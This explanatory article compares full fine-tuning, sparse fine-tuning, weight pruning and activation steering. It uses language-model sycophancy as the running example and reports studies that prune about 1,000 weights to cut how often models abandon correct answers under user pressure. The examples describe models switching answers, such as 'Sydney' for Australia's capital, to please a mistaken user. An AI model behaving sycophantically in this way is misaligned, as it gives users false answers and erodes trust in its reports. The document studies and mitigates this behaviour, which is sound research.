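# Sparse fine-tuning and activation steering as cheap alternatives to full fine-tuning

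## What do full fine-tuning, sparse fine-tuning and activation steering each change?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its developers first train it on a large body of text, then adapt it, for example to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. The most thorough way to adapt it is full fine-tuning, which is further training that can change every weight in the model. The weights are the numbers that training sets. Even a modest model now has billions of them, so full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory and produces a second model as large as the first.

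Sparse fine-tuning trains a small selected set of the existing weights and freezes the rest. Weight pruning, a related method, sets selected weights to zero without further training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the intermediate results the model computes as it runs, or subtracts it from them. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches with prompting and describes fine-tuning as acting on the weights, prompting on the input, and steering on the intermediate results.

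Sycophancy, undue deference to what the user believes or wants to hear, is a convenient test case. For example, a sycophantic model might answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user adds "I think it's Sydney." In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested for this by taking multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, adding a comment in which the user favored a wrong option or doubted the right one, and counting how often the model changed its answer.

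### One token, one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For the last token of the Australia prompt, where the model must begin its answer, the model looks up a starting list. Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes to it stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

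Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of heads (32 per layer in this model) that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. For example, a head might carry information about "Sydney" and "I think" to the last position. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's 4,096 numbers by weight matrices and applies a non-linear function to get 14,336 intermediate numbers, then multiplies those by another matrix to get 4,096 numbers again. Each of the 14,336 intermediate units is an MLP neuron. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and the model's answer depends on the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney".

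The weights are the entries of all these matrices. They are stored in a file and are the same for every prompt. The activations are the lists of numbers that the layers produce for a token, and the model computes them afresh for each input. At any one point in the model, there are far fewer activations than weights. The MLP of a single Llama 3 layer has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million weights, while the output of that layer for one token is 4,096 numbers. This difference is much of the reason steering needs so few resources.

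### How training moves the weights

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. The gradient is the set of rates at which the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. Training repeatedly uses the gradient to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the example, and then a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers.

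Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Its loss for a prompt x and an answer y is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y), which is small when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. To reduce sycophancy, the training examples would show a mistaken user and a reply that sticks to the correct answer, "Canberra".

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, which are scored with a reward. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the update follows the gradient of each answer's log-probability multiplied by its reward, so rewarded answers become more likely. Here, correct answers would be rewarded regardless of what the user had claimed.

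Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can run either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W: W′ = W + BA (up to a scaling constant). The rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A, so at rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row.

### The same repair, made in different places

Full fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data would let every matrix in every layer change slightly. Sparse fine-tuning would use the same data and loss but update only the chosen weights. Shapira and colleagues instead used pruning. They scored weights by how much removing each one should suppress sycophantic answers, then zeroed 1,000 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. That is about one in ten million of the eligible weights, and fewer than one row of a matrix contains.

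Steering starts from contrast pairs, two inputs alike except that one shows the sycophantic behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The difference between the activations they produce gives a direction v. During generation, the activation h at some layer becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. If v points towards sycophancy, a negative α subtracts that direction. Removing the addition restores the original model. A sparse edit can also be undone, but only if the old values were kept.

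Weight edits and activation edits are closely related. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes a weight update as W + δW and an activation update as h + δh, and notes that the latter resembles a rank-1 LoRA update constrained to a single direction. If a matrix receives the input x, a rank-1 update changes its output from Wx to Wx + B(Ax). Since Ax is a single number, the output shifts along the direction B by an amount that depends on x. A plain steering vector changes the output to Wx + αv, which also shifts it along one direction, but by the same amount for every x. This difference matters a lot in the sycophancy case, because the steering vector adds the same push whether the user is wrong or right.

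### How small the files are

Assume a model of 8 billion weights that stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

| Edit | What the file holds | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 8 billion × 2 bytes | about 16 GB |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 3 million adapter numbers | 3 million × 2 bytes | about 6 MB |
| Sparse edit of 1,000 weights | new values and their positions | 1,000 × (2 + 8) bytes | about 10 KB |
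| One steering vector | one number per dimension of the residual stream | 4,096 × 2 bytes | about 8 KB |

The top figure is close to the 17 GB that *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives for Llama-3.1-8B in 16-bit form. The 3 million comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which the AI company Thinking Machines added up the sizes of the two thin matrices for every weight matrix in the same model.

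Positions take up most of the sparse file. The table assumes eight bytes per position because four bytes can number only about 4.3 billion weights, and the model has 8 billion. Each changed weight therefore takes 10 bytes, including its new value, so the file is as large as the full model once a fifth of the weights have changed. Well before that point, it would take less space to replace the positions with a one-bit marker for every weight, which adds up to 1 GB. Pruning takes slightly less space than the table shows because the new value is always zero, so the file needs only the positions.

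These savings help anyone who wants to keep many variants of one model, but they apply only to the edit. Running any variant still requires the 16 GB of base weights in memory, and a model with 1,000 altered weights does as much arithmetic per token as the original.

### What training still costs

Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) counts one extra byte for the gradient and two for these averages for every byte of trainable weights. The 8-billion-weight model therefore needs 16 GB for weights, 16 GB for gradients and 32 GB for the averages, or 64 GB before counting activations. In practice, the survey puts the total at 12 to 20 times the memory of the weights.

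Sparse fine-tuning can remove most of the extra memory that training needs for gradients and optimiser state. With 1,000 trainable weights, these take up a few kilobytes. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates that, for several sparse optimisers, the gradient and any optimiser state shrink in proportion to the share of active weights, while the dense network stays in memory at full size. Its totals omit activations, which the backward pass also needs.

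Computation falls much less. For a square matrix with N rows, Thinking Machines count N² multiplications for the forward pass, N² to carry the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² for the gradient of the matrix's own weights. Freezing the matrix removes only the last of these, so LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much computation per pass as full fine-tuning. Sparse fine-tuning spread over all the layers can save about as much at best, but it often saves nothing, because the easy implementation computes the whole gradient and then zeroes the entries for frozen weights. Lialin and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2024, judged unrestricted sparsity impractical on the hardware of the time. Freezing whole early layers helps more. *RoSA* (2026) rotates which layers are trainable and keeps optimiser state for only some of their weights. Its frozen early layers need neither weight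 gradients nor the stored activations used to compute them.

Pruning requires no training, but it does require backward passes, at least in the sycophancy study, where the weights to prune are chosen using gradients on 512 examples of the unwanted behaviour and on a further set of behaviours to preserve. Making a steering vector from contrast pairs requires only forward passes. Applying the vector takes 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer, which is negligible compared with the model's billions of multiplications.

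Steering requires the ability to read and alter activations during a run, which ordinary users of a hosted model generally don't have. Shapira and colleagues tried anti-sycophancy prompts on GPT-5.6 and Claude models, but they ran their steering and pruning experiments on models with downloadable weights. Steering also requires choosing a layer and a strength, and finding good ones takes test runs that the 8 KB figure doesn't include.

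### Few weights, few numbers, few directions

People describe all of these as small edits, but "small" can mean that few weights change, that training adjusts few numbers, or that the edit shifts activations in few directions. An edit can be small by one of these measures and very large by another.

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. Training only the diagonal changes 4,096 of them, about 0.02%, but each of the 4,096 output numbers can then move independently of the others. The update therefore has full rank, meaning that it can shift the output in every possible direction. A rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix trains 8,192 numbers and changes practically all 16.8 million entries, but it shifts the output along the same line for every input.

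In real methods, the share of parameters trained can also differ from the share changed, and Lialin and colleagues list the two separately. DiffPruning, a sparse method in their survey, trains twice as many numbers as the model has weights but changes only 0.5% of the weights. Intrinsic SAID trains a short list of numbers, at most 0.1% of the number of weights, and changes every weight by spreading them over the network with a fixed transformation. The smallest edit among the main results for TinyLoRA, a method from Morris and colleagues, consists of 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes in all. These numbers are coefficients on fixed random matrices, which the method combines with the leading directions of each existing weight matrix. Groups of weight matrices share the same coefficients, so the 13 numbers alter weights throughout the model.

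Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL with full fine-tuning. They found that RL had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, although training was free to change all of them, while SFT had changed 85% to 94%. The RL updates they checked still had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which means they spanned almost all the directions available to a weight update.

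Zeroing 1,000 weights changes few weights and trains nothing, but it may act in hundreds of directions. A steering vector changes no weights and acts in one direction at the layer where it is added, though later non-linear layers can spread the effect. A successful sparse edit is some evidence that control of a behaviour is concentrated in a few weights, while a successful steering vector is some evidence that the behaviour varies along a line in the activations. Success with 13 trained numbers supports neither claim directly, and is mostly evidence about how little information the training had to supply.

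The number of changed weights depends on the threshold for counting a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, uses a threshold of 1% of the typical spread of the weights in each matrix. By that standard, no weights changed in a full fine-tuning run on a 14-billion-weight model or in a LoRA run on a 32-billion-weight one. The 5% to 30% figure therefore depends partly on how far weights moved, whereas the count of 1,000 zeroed weights is exact and was fixed in advance.

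The count of trained numbers can also be ambiguous, because a method may train different weights at different steps. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that updates about 1.4 million numbers in any one step but may update 44 million over the whole run. The LoRA it competes with trains 9 million, so the sparse method updates fewer numbers than LoRA in each step but may update more over the whole run.

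## How are the few weights chosen?

Shapira and colleagues chose the 1,000 weights they zeroed from billions of candidates. That is far too many to test one at a time, so a sparse method needs a way of choosing that takes little compute. The simplest is to always pick the same kind of weight, whatever the behaviour. Other methods measure how strongly each weight affects the model's answers, learn which weights to use during training, or estimate how removing each weight would affect one particular behaviour.

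The early rules come from work on BERT, a 2018 language model that can label a passage when a small classification layer is added on top. The larger version has 330 million weights. Researchers wanted to store many task-specific versions of one model in little space. They usually tested on GLUE, a set of English tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another.

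### Always the same kind of weight

*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained only BERT's bias terms and the classification layer, and it used the same set of weights for every task. The bias terms are the numbers in b when a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds b to get Wx + b. They make up less than 0.1% of the model.

Changing the bias b by an amount d shifts the layer's output by d for every input, as a steering vector would. But BitFit learns its shifts by gradient descent and applies them at many points in the network at once.

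On the smaller BERT model, BitFit scored 82.4 on GLUE's validation data, against 82.3 for full fine-tuning. To test whether bias terms were special, Ben-Zaken and colleagues also trained an equal number of randomly chosen weights. These scored 78.5, or 79.5 when chosen as whole rows and columns. The choice matters, but perhaps less than those figures suggest. The fully frozen network scored 62.1, so random weights still gave about four fifths of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

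A fixed class can also include weights that have no effect on the output, such as the key biases in attention. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from other tokens, then normalises the scores so that they sum to one. Adding the same bias to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the normalisation cancels the shift. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that the key biases did not change during training. The query biases and those of the first MLP matrix changed most, and training only these two kinds (0.04% of the model) gave a score of 81.1.

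On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, BitFit beat full fine-tuning when there were few training examples but did worse when there were many. None of the models in the paper was larger than BERT-large, so the results are weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

### Weights that the answers are sensitive to

Some models, such as Google's T5, have no bias vectors at all. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, wanted a rule that would work on any network, and they chose weights by their Fisher information. Suppose every weight changes slightly, and call the list of changes δ. The model's probabilities for its answers then shift by an amount roughly proportional to δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which for BERT-large comes to about 10¹⁷ entries, so Sung and colleagues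 kept only the diagonal. For weight i they estimated it as

Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log p(yₙ | xₙ) / ∂wᵢ)²

where the sum runs over N examples and yₙ is the correct label for input xₙ. A large value means that a small change in the weight would change the model's answers a lot. The method, FISH Mask, ranks all the weights by this number, trains the top k and leaves the set fixed throughout training.

Strictly, Fisher information averages over the labels that the model itself would give. Using the correct labels instead takes less computation, and the two versions scored almost the same. Estimating the Fisher information from 32 examples was enough to reach the best validation scores, although Sung and colleagues used 1,024 in their GLUE experiments.

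Training only 0.5% of BERT-large's weights, about 1.65 million, FISH Mask scored 82.6 on GLUE's test data. Full fine-tuning scored 82.5, and training a random 0.5% scored 76.8. Most of the random set's shortfall came from three tasks with small training sets. On CoLA, the grammaticality task, it scored 43.2, against 61.0 for full fine-tuning. Choosing the weights well may therefore matter most when data is scarce, though the random set did slightly better than full fine-tuning on STS-B, another task with a small training set.

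Choosing the weights in advance works less well when the network has to learn from scratch. Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and got 93.9% accuracy with ordinary training, but only 78.5% when they updated the same 0.5% of the weights throughout. Choosing a new 0.5% on every pass through the data raised accuracy to 90.5%. So part of FISH Mask's success on BERT is probably due to how much the model had already learned.

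The Fisher score squares the gradient, which discards its sign. The score can show that a weight matters for the task, but not which way to move it or whether unrelated abilities depend on it. That is tolerable for fine-tuning, where the gradient supplies a direction at every step, but a much bigger problem for pruning, which can only set weights to zero.

### Learning the set during training

Diff pruning, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns which weights to change for each task. As Sung and colleagues and Ben-Zaken and colleagues describe it, the method freezes the original weights and learns a sparse set of differences to add to them. Each weight w effectively becomes w + md, where d is a learned change and m is 1 if the change is applied and 0 if it isn't.

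To keep the list sparse, the training loss includes a penalty on the number of open gates. This number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, and diff pruning replaces it with a smooth approximation. A weight then tends to stay in the set only if changing it lowers the task loss by more than its open gate adds to the penalty. The drawback is that training needs memory to store and update both a gate and a change for every weight, which is presumably why Lialin and colleagues count twice as many trained numbers as the model has weights.

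Sung and colleagues ran all these methods on BERT-large, with the following GLUE test scores:

| Method | Share of weights changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 82.5 |
| FISH Mask | 0.5% | 82.6 |
| Diff pruning | 0.5% | 81.5 |
| Random set | 0.5% | 76.8 |
| FISH Mask | 0.08% | 81.3 |
| BitFit | 0.08% | 81.2 |

When only 0.08% of the weights were trained, scoring every weight to choose them gained almost nothing over training the bias terms. Diff pruning's one-point deficit is less certain, because Guo and colleagues' own test results, as Ben-Zaken and colleagues quote them, show that it and full fine-tuning both scored 81.5. All the sensible selection rules did much better than choosing weights at random, and the differences among them were small on these tasks.

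### Scoring a weight by the effect of removing it

Pruning requires a more specific quantity, the effect of setting a weight to zero on one behaviour. Testing this directly would take a separate run for every weight, but the gradient estimates the effect for all of them at once.

Take a prompt x to which the model gives a sycophantic answer y, and let ℓ = −log p(y | x) be the loss on that answer. If a weight w moves by a small step s, the loss changes by about s × ∂ℓ/∂w. Setting the weight to zero is a step of −w, so

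Δ = ℓ(with w = 0) − ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

Removing a weight with a positive Δ should raise the loss on the sycophantic answer, making that answer less likely, while removing one with a negative Δ should make the model more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues average Δ over 512 examples in which the model gave in to the user, and call the result the pruning score. The examples are split evenly between two question sets, between wrong suggestions and mere doubts, and between single messages and objections the user raises after a correct answer. This variety makes high scores less likely for weights tied to one phrasing.

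A weight that supports sycophancy may support other behaviors too, so each weight also gets a preservation score. This is the average of |Δ| over 512 other examples, half of them general instructions and half factual questions with no opinion from the user. The absolute value keeps increases and decreases in loss from canceling out. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.3 on half of these examples and lower it by 0.3 on the rest, the signed average would be zero even though removal would disturb every answer.

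Within each weight matrix, Shapira and colleagues first protect the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores, about 840 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. They then rank the remaining weights in that matrix by pruning score and convert the ranks to percentiles, because raw scores can differ in scale from one matrix to another. Finally, they pool these remaining weights across all the matrices and zero the 1,000 with the highest percentiles.

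This ranking selects weights from every matrix, roughly in proportion to its size, because every matrix has a top percentile. Llama-3.1-8B has about 7 billion eligible weights, so about eight are pruned from each MLP matrix and two or three from each 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix. The pruned weights would be spread over all the layers even if sycophancy depended mainly on a few layers, so their spread isn't evidence about where in the model the behaviour is located.

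The procedure, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). That paper defines the score as w × ∂ℓ/∂w, without the minus sign used in the other paper, so the weights to prune are those with the most negative scores. When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights at the opposite end of the scale, the targeted behaviour became stronger.

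Orgad and colleagues also found that scores worked better when computed without the markup that separates user and assistant turns in a chat, perhaps because including it also selects weights that only process the format. For the preservation score, 412 examples worked better than 128, and larger samples brought no meaningful gain. They chose how many weights to prune and how many to protect by testing several settings on held-out data, which adds to the computation the method requires.

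### Three weights

The following numbers are invented and much larger than real scores would be. "Target gradient" is the gradient of the loss on sycophantic answers, and "preservation gradient" is the gradient on behaviour that should not change. Each gradient is treated as coming from a single example.

| Weight | Value | Target gradient | Preservation gradient | Pruning score | Disturbance | Decision |
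|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.02 | +0.4 | 0.01 | prune |
| B | −0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.3 | 0.4 | protect |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | not needed | −0.15 | not needed | leave |

A's pruning score is −0.5 × −0.8 = +0.4, so zeroing it should suppress sycophancy, and it would disturb other behaviour by only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. B's score is nearly as high, at −(−0.2) × 1.5 = +0.3, but zeroing it would change the loss on preserved behaviour by 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. C's score is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15, so zeroing it should make the sycophantic answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, which would make the three scores −0.4, −0.3 and +0.15.

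A Fisher-style rule would instead rank B first, even though other behaviour depends on it most, because the squared target gradients are 0.64 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.25 for C. The Fisher score also ignores a weight's current value, whereas the attribution score is close to zero for any weight that is already close to zero, since removing it would do almost nothing. Such a weight might still be an excellent one to train.

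### When many weights go at once

Shapira and colleagues compute every score on the original model and then zero all 1,000 weights together. The sum of the individual scores predicts the combined effect only if the weights act independently.

Suppose the loss on the sycophantic answer is 5 − uv, where the weights u and v both equal 1. Each weight has a score of +1, so adding the scores gives a predicted rise of 2 if both are removed. The actual rise is only 1, from 4 to 5, which is the same as removing either weight alone, because uv is zero once either is removed.

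Now suppose the loss is 4 + (1 − u)(1 − v), again with both weights equal to 1. Removing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged because the other compensates for it, so both get a score of zero and the rule would not select them. But removing both raises the loss by 1.

The first-order estimate leaves out the second-order term, ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j moves. In the two examples this term is −1 and +1, which equals the error in each case. The term also includes each weight's interaction with itself (i = j), so the estimate can be wrong even when only one weight is removed, if the gradient changes a lot between the weight's current value and zero. Real networks also have third-order and higher terms.

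Shapira and colleagues point out that these errors may be large even though only 1,000 weights change, because the loss may curve sharply along the weights that the rule selects. They use the estimates only to choose weights, and they measure every reported effect after zeroing them. Errors in the estimates therefore don't undermine their claims about what the edit does, but could mean that these are not the best 1,000 weights. When they repeated the selection with newly sampled examples, 70% to 85% of the weights were the same, so the choice is fairly stable but depends partly on the sample.

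### Choosing neurons, heads or subcomponents

Other methods choose larger units and train all the weights in each. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) looks for units that help predict sycophancy in Google's 2- and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person could recognise.

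They first run sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples through the model and pass the inputs of selected MLPs through existing sparse autoencoders. They record each feature's maximum and average over the text, then train a probe, a simple classifier that here computes a weighted sum of these values, to separate the two groups. Features with large coefficients are the most useful for telling the groups apart. Finally, they use the autoencoder's decoder to translate the coefficients for the maximum values back into the coordinates of the MLP input.

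Across the chosen layers, O'Brien and colleagues take the largest entries that together make up 20% of the total. This selects 3.2% of the units in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one. They call these units neurons, but the decoded list has one entry for each number entering the MLP, so the units appear to be positions in the MLP's input and output, not the intermediate units usually called neurons.

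Probing sparse autoencoder features gives a more natural cutoff than probing the raw activations. O'Brien and colleagues found that the autoencoder probe had a few very large coefficients, while the raw-activation probe's coefficients clustered together without outliers. The raw-activation probe is simpler, though, and was at least as accurate in one of their comparisons. The paper's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. It reports 93% to 100% for the autoencoder probe in one passage and 80% in another, and 100% and then 60% for the raw-activation probe.

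A more basic weakness of selecting units with a probe is that a unit can help predict sycophancy without helping to cause it, for example if it activates when the user states an opinion. Unlike attribution scores, the probe's coefficients don't even estimate a unit's effect on the model's answer, so the evidence that the selected units matter has to come from training them and seeing how behaviour changes.

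Path patching tests for such an effect directly, usually on attention heads. It runs the model on two versions of a prompt, for example with and without the user's wrong opinion, and copies a head's output from one run into the other along chosen routes through the network. If the answer changes, information travelling from that head along those routes affected it. Chen and colleagues used path patching to select heads for fine-tuning against sycophancy, and O'Brien and colleagues trained the top 48 heads as a comparison for their own method. Choosing whole heads is much coarser than choosing single weights, since one head's share of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the Llama model described earlier is 524,288 weights. Path patching is also slower, because testing heads one by one takes many runs, while a backward pass scores every weight in the model.

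All these units are parts that the network's designers laid down, and a behaviour need not line up with any of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find better units by splitting up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-1 matrix that outputs the direction u, scaled by how much of the direction v is present in the input. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, and a remainder term covers whatever they miss. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces so that as few as possible matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the others should have little effect on the output, even if the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible.

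One 2026 proposal was to fine-tune a model by rescaling a few of these subcomponents. Training keeps every u and v fixed and adjusts only a multiplier m on each selected subcomponent, starting from 1. Setting m to 0 removes the subcomponent, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses it. Each multiplier changes the layer's output by (m − 1)(vᵀx)u, so it has no effect on inputs with no component along v. This is a rank-1 LoRA with fixed directions and a trainable strength, so like any rank-1 LoRA it can change nearly every entry of the matrix.

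With this method, someone can look at which inputs activate a subcomponent before deciding to change it, but rescaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already computes. It also requires decomposing the model first. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated their decomposition on a four-layer model with 67 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model above.

### Keeping all the other weights fixed

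Once the weights are chosen, pruning sets them to zero. Training updates them and freezes the rest, usually with a gradient mask that has a 1 for every trainable weight and a 0 for every frozen one. Ordinary gradient descent replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the step size. With a mask m, the updated weight is w − ηmg.

For example, suppose only weight A from the table above is trainable. Training now uses the loss on the desired answer. Suppose the gradients of that loss for A, B and C are 0.6, −1.1 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the mask (1, 0, 0) gives 0.6, 0 and 0. With a step size of 0.01, A moves from 0.5 to 0.494, while B stays at −0.2 and C at 0.3.

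O'Brien and colleagues apply such a mask to the three matrices of each selected MLP. For each unit, they leave one column trainable in each of the two matrices that take in the MLP's input, and one row in the matrix that produces its output. Changing even a few weights can do a lot of damage, so to limit it they also add a penalty to the loss for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model.

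A weight can still change during training even when its gradient is masked. O'Brien and colleagues train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. A frozen weight would therefore drift towards zero unless the program also exempts it from the decay. Adam also uses running averages of past gradients, so if the mask changes partway through training, a newly frozen weight can keep moving for a while. It is safer to apply the mask to the final update, or to copy the frozen weights' original values back after each step.

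## How much does behaviour change when only those weights are edited?

If zeroing a set of weights weakens a behaviour, the original model was relying on those weights for it, at least in part. If training the weights weakens the behaviour, this shows only that changing them is enough to shift it, and they may have played no part in it before. When Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained randomly chosen weights in BERT, they got about four fifths of the improvement from full fine-tuning, even though those weights had no special connection to the tasks.

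Orgad and colleagues point out that zeroing every weight except the selected ones destroys the model. The selected weights can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

### Zeroing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues report sycophancy as a flip rate, the percentage of questions on which the user's comment makes a model abandon a correct answer. They tested the pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions they had not used to choose the 1,000 weights. In the table below, all rows except the last use new questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA, the two datasets that supplied the examples for choosing the weights. The last row uses a third dataset, OpenBookQA. The "steered" columns give the flip rates with a steering vector instead of pruning.

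| Form of pressure | Llama original | Llama pruned | Llama steered | Qwen original | Qwen pruned | Qwen steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as the selection examples | 57.4 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.3 |
| More natural wording | 54.2 | 35.7 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 31.6 | 49.9 |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 73.6 | 36.0 | 68.7 |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 33.3 |
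| User gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 85.3 | 72.1 | 45.5 | 66.4 |
| Same wording, OpenBookQA | 58.9 | 39.0 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 31.7 | 52.2 |

Across the study's twelve conditions, pruning removed 29% to 43% of Llama's flips and 32% to 62% of Qwen's. That is a large effect for an edit to one weight in ten million, but much of the sycophancy remained, including more than half of Llama's flips in every condition. All the reported results come from pruning 1,000 weights, so they don't show whether pruning more would remove the remaining flips or start to damage the model.

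The effect clearly extends to users who hoped for a particular answer ("I'd be pleased if you said B") or argued for one, although none of the examples used to choose the weights included such users. The arguments were weak, for example that the question's wording ruled out the other choices, but they swayed Llama more than any other form of pressure, both before and after pruning. The pushback row is a weaker test of generalisation because the user objected to the model's answer in half of the selection examples.

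As a control, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random weights, matched to the targeted weights in magnitude and in number per matrix. This changed the flip rate by at most half a percentage point in any condition, so the drop in sycophancy depends on which weights are zeroed.

Shapira and colleagues also ran twelve general tests. Llama's largest loss was on OpenBookQA without any pressure from the user, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 74.4%. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, rose slightly from 57.0% to 57.7%. Qwen lost a little more, falling from 67.9% to 64.3% on MMLU and from 40.9% to 37.2% on a set of Python problems. Random pruning left those two scores at 67.5% and 41.5%, so Qwen's losses probably come from the particular weights removed. The losses are small, but their description, "largely preserved", fits Llama better than Qwen.

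A system prompt asking the model to consider whether the user's claim was correct before agreeing sometimes reduced sycophancy more than pruning did. On questions with the original wording, it lowered Llama's flip rate to 21.8%, compared with 37.5% for pruning. But it also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 57.0% to 35.9%, and it helped much less when the user gave an argument, leaving the flip rate at 79.2%. On Qwen, the same prompt lowered the flip rate only from 51.3% to 48.3% with the original wording, but from 73.6% to 41.8% when the user hoped for a certain answer.

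### Steering vectors and probes on the same task

The steering vector in this comparison was the average difference between activations at the prompt's last token with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. Shapira and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate questions, then added the vector only at that token. Steering usually reduced flips by a few percentage points. The main exception was Llama's response to users who hoped for a certain answer, where steering did almost as well as pruning. On the OpenBookQA version of that test, the flip rate was slightly lower with steering (44.8%) than with pruning (45.2%).

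Steering also damaged Llama much more than pruning did. It reduced Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 62.4% to 21.6%, while pruning left it at 61.6%. Steering reduced Qwen's accuracy only from 39.6% to 36.2%.

The comparison was set up in a way that favours pruning, though. Shapira and colleagues picked the steering setting that most improved the score of the correct answer relative to the suggested one on sycophancy prompts, without penalising harm to other abilities, while the pruning method explicitly protected weights that other abilities depend on. This simple vector worked badly here, but that is weak evidence about steering in general.

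The study also trained a probe to recognise sycophantic responses from activations. Averaged over the two models, its accuracy was 99.4% on new questions with the training wording, but close to chance when the user pushed back after an answer (50.8%) or gave an argument (51.8%). The probe still scored a sycophantic response above a non-sycophantic one about 79% of the time under pushback and 75% of the time with arguments. But the cutoff between the two classes no longer separated them reliably, so a working detector would have to reset it for each form of pressure.

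The probe's training examples contained only wrong suggestions in a single message, while the pruning examples also included doubts and objections. That variety may explain part of pruning's better generalisation.

### The pruned models also accept fewer good corrections

A model should change its answer when a reliable source corrects it. After choosing which weights to prune, Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions the model had initially got wrong. They added a statement from a professor, a textbook or a software tool that either gave the right answer or cast doubt on the wrong one. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained such a source.

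Pruning weakened these updates as well. Flip rates fell in nearly every condition, whether following the claim would have helped or hurt. The table below gives the average change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer. The change is measured as how much an assertion raised the log-odds of the asserted answer, or how much a doubt lowered the log-odds of the doubted one.

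| Claim added to the question | Llama original | Llama pruned | Qwen original | Qwen pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
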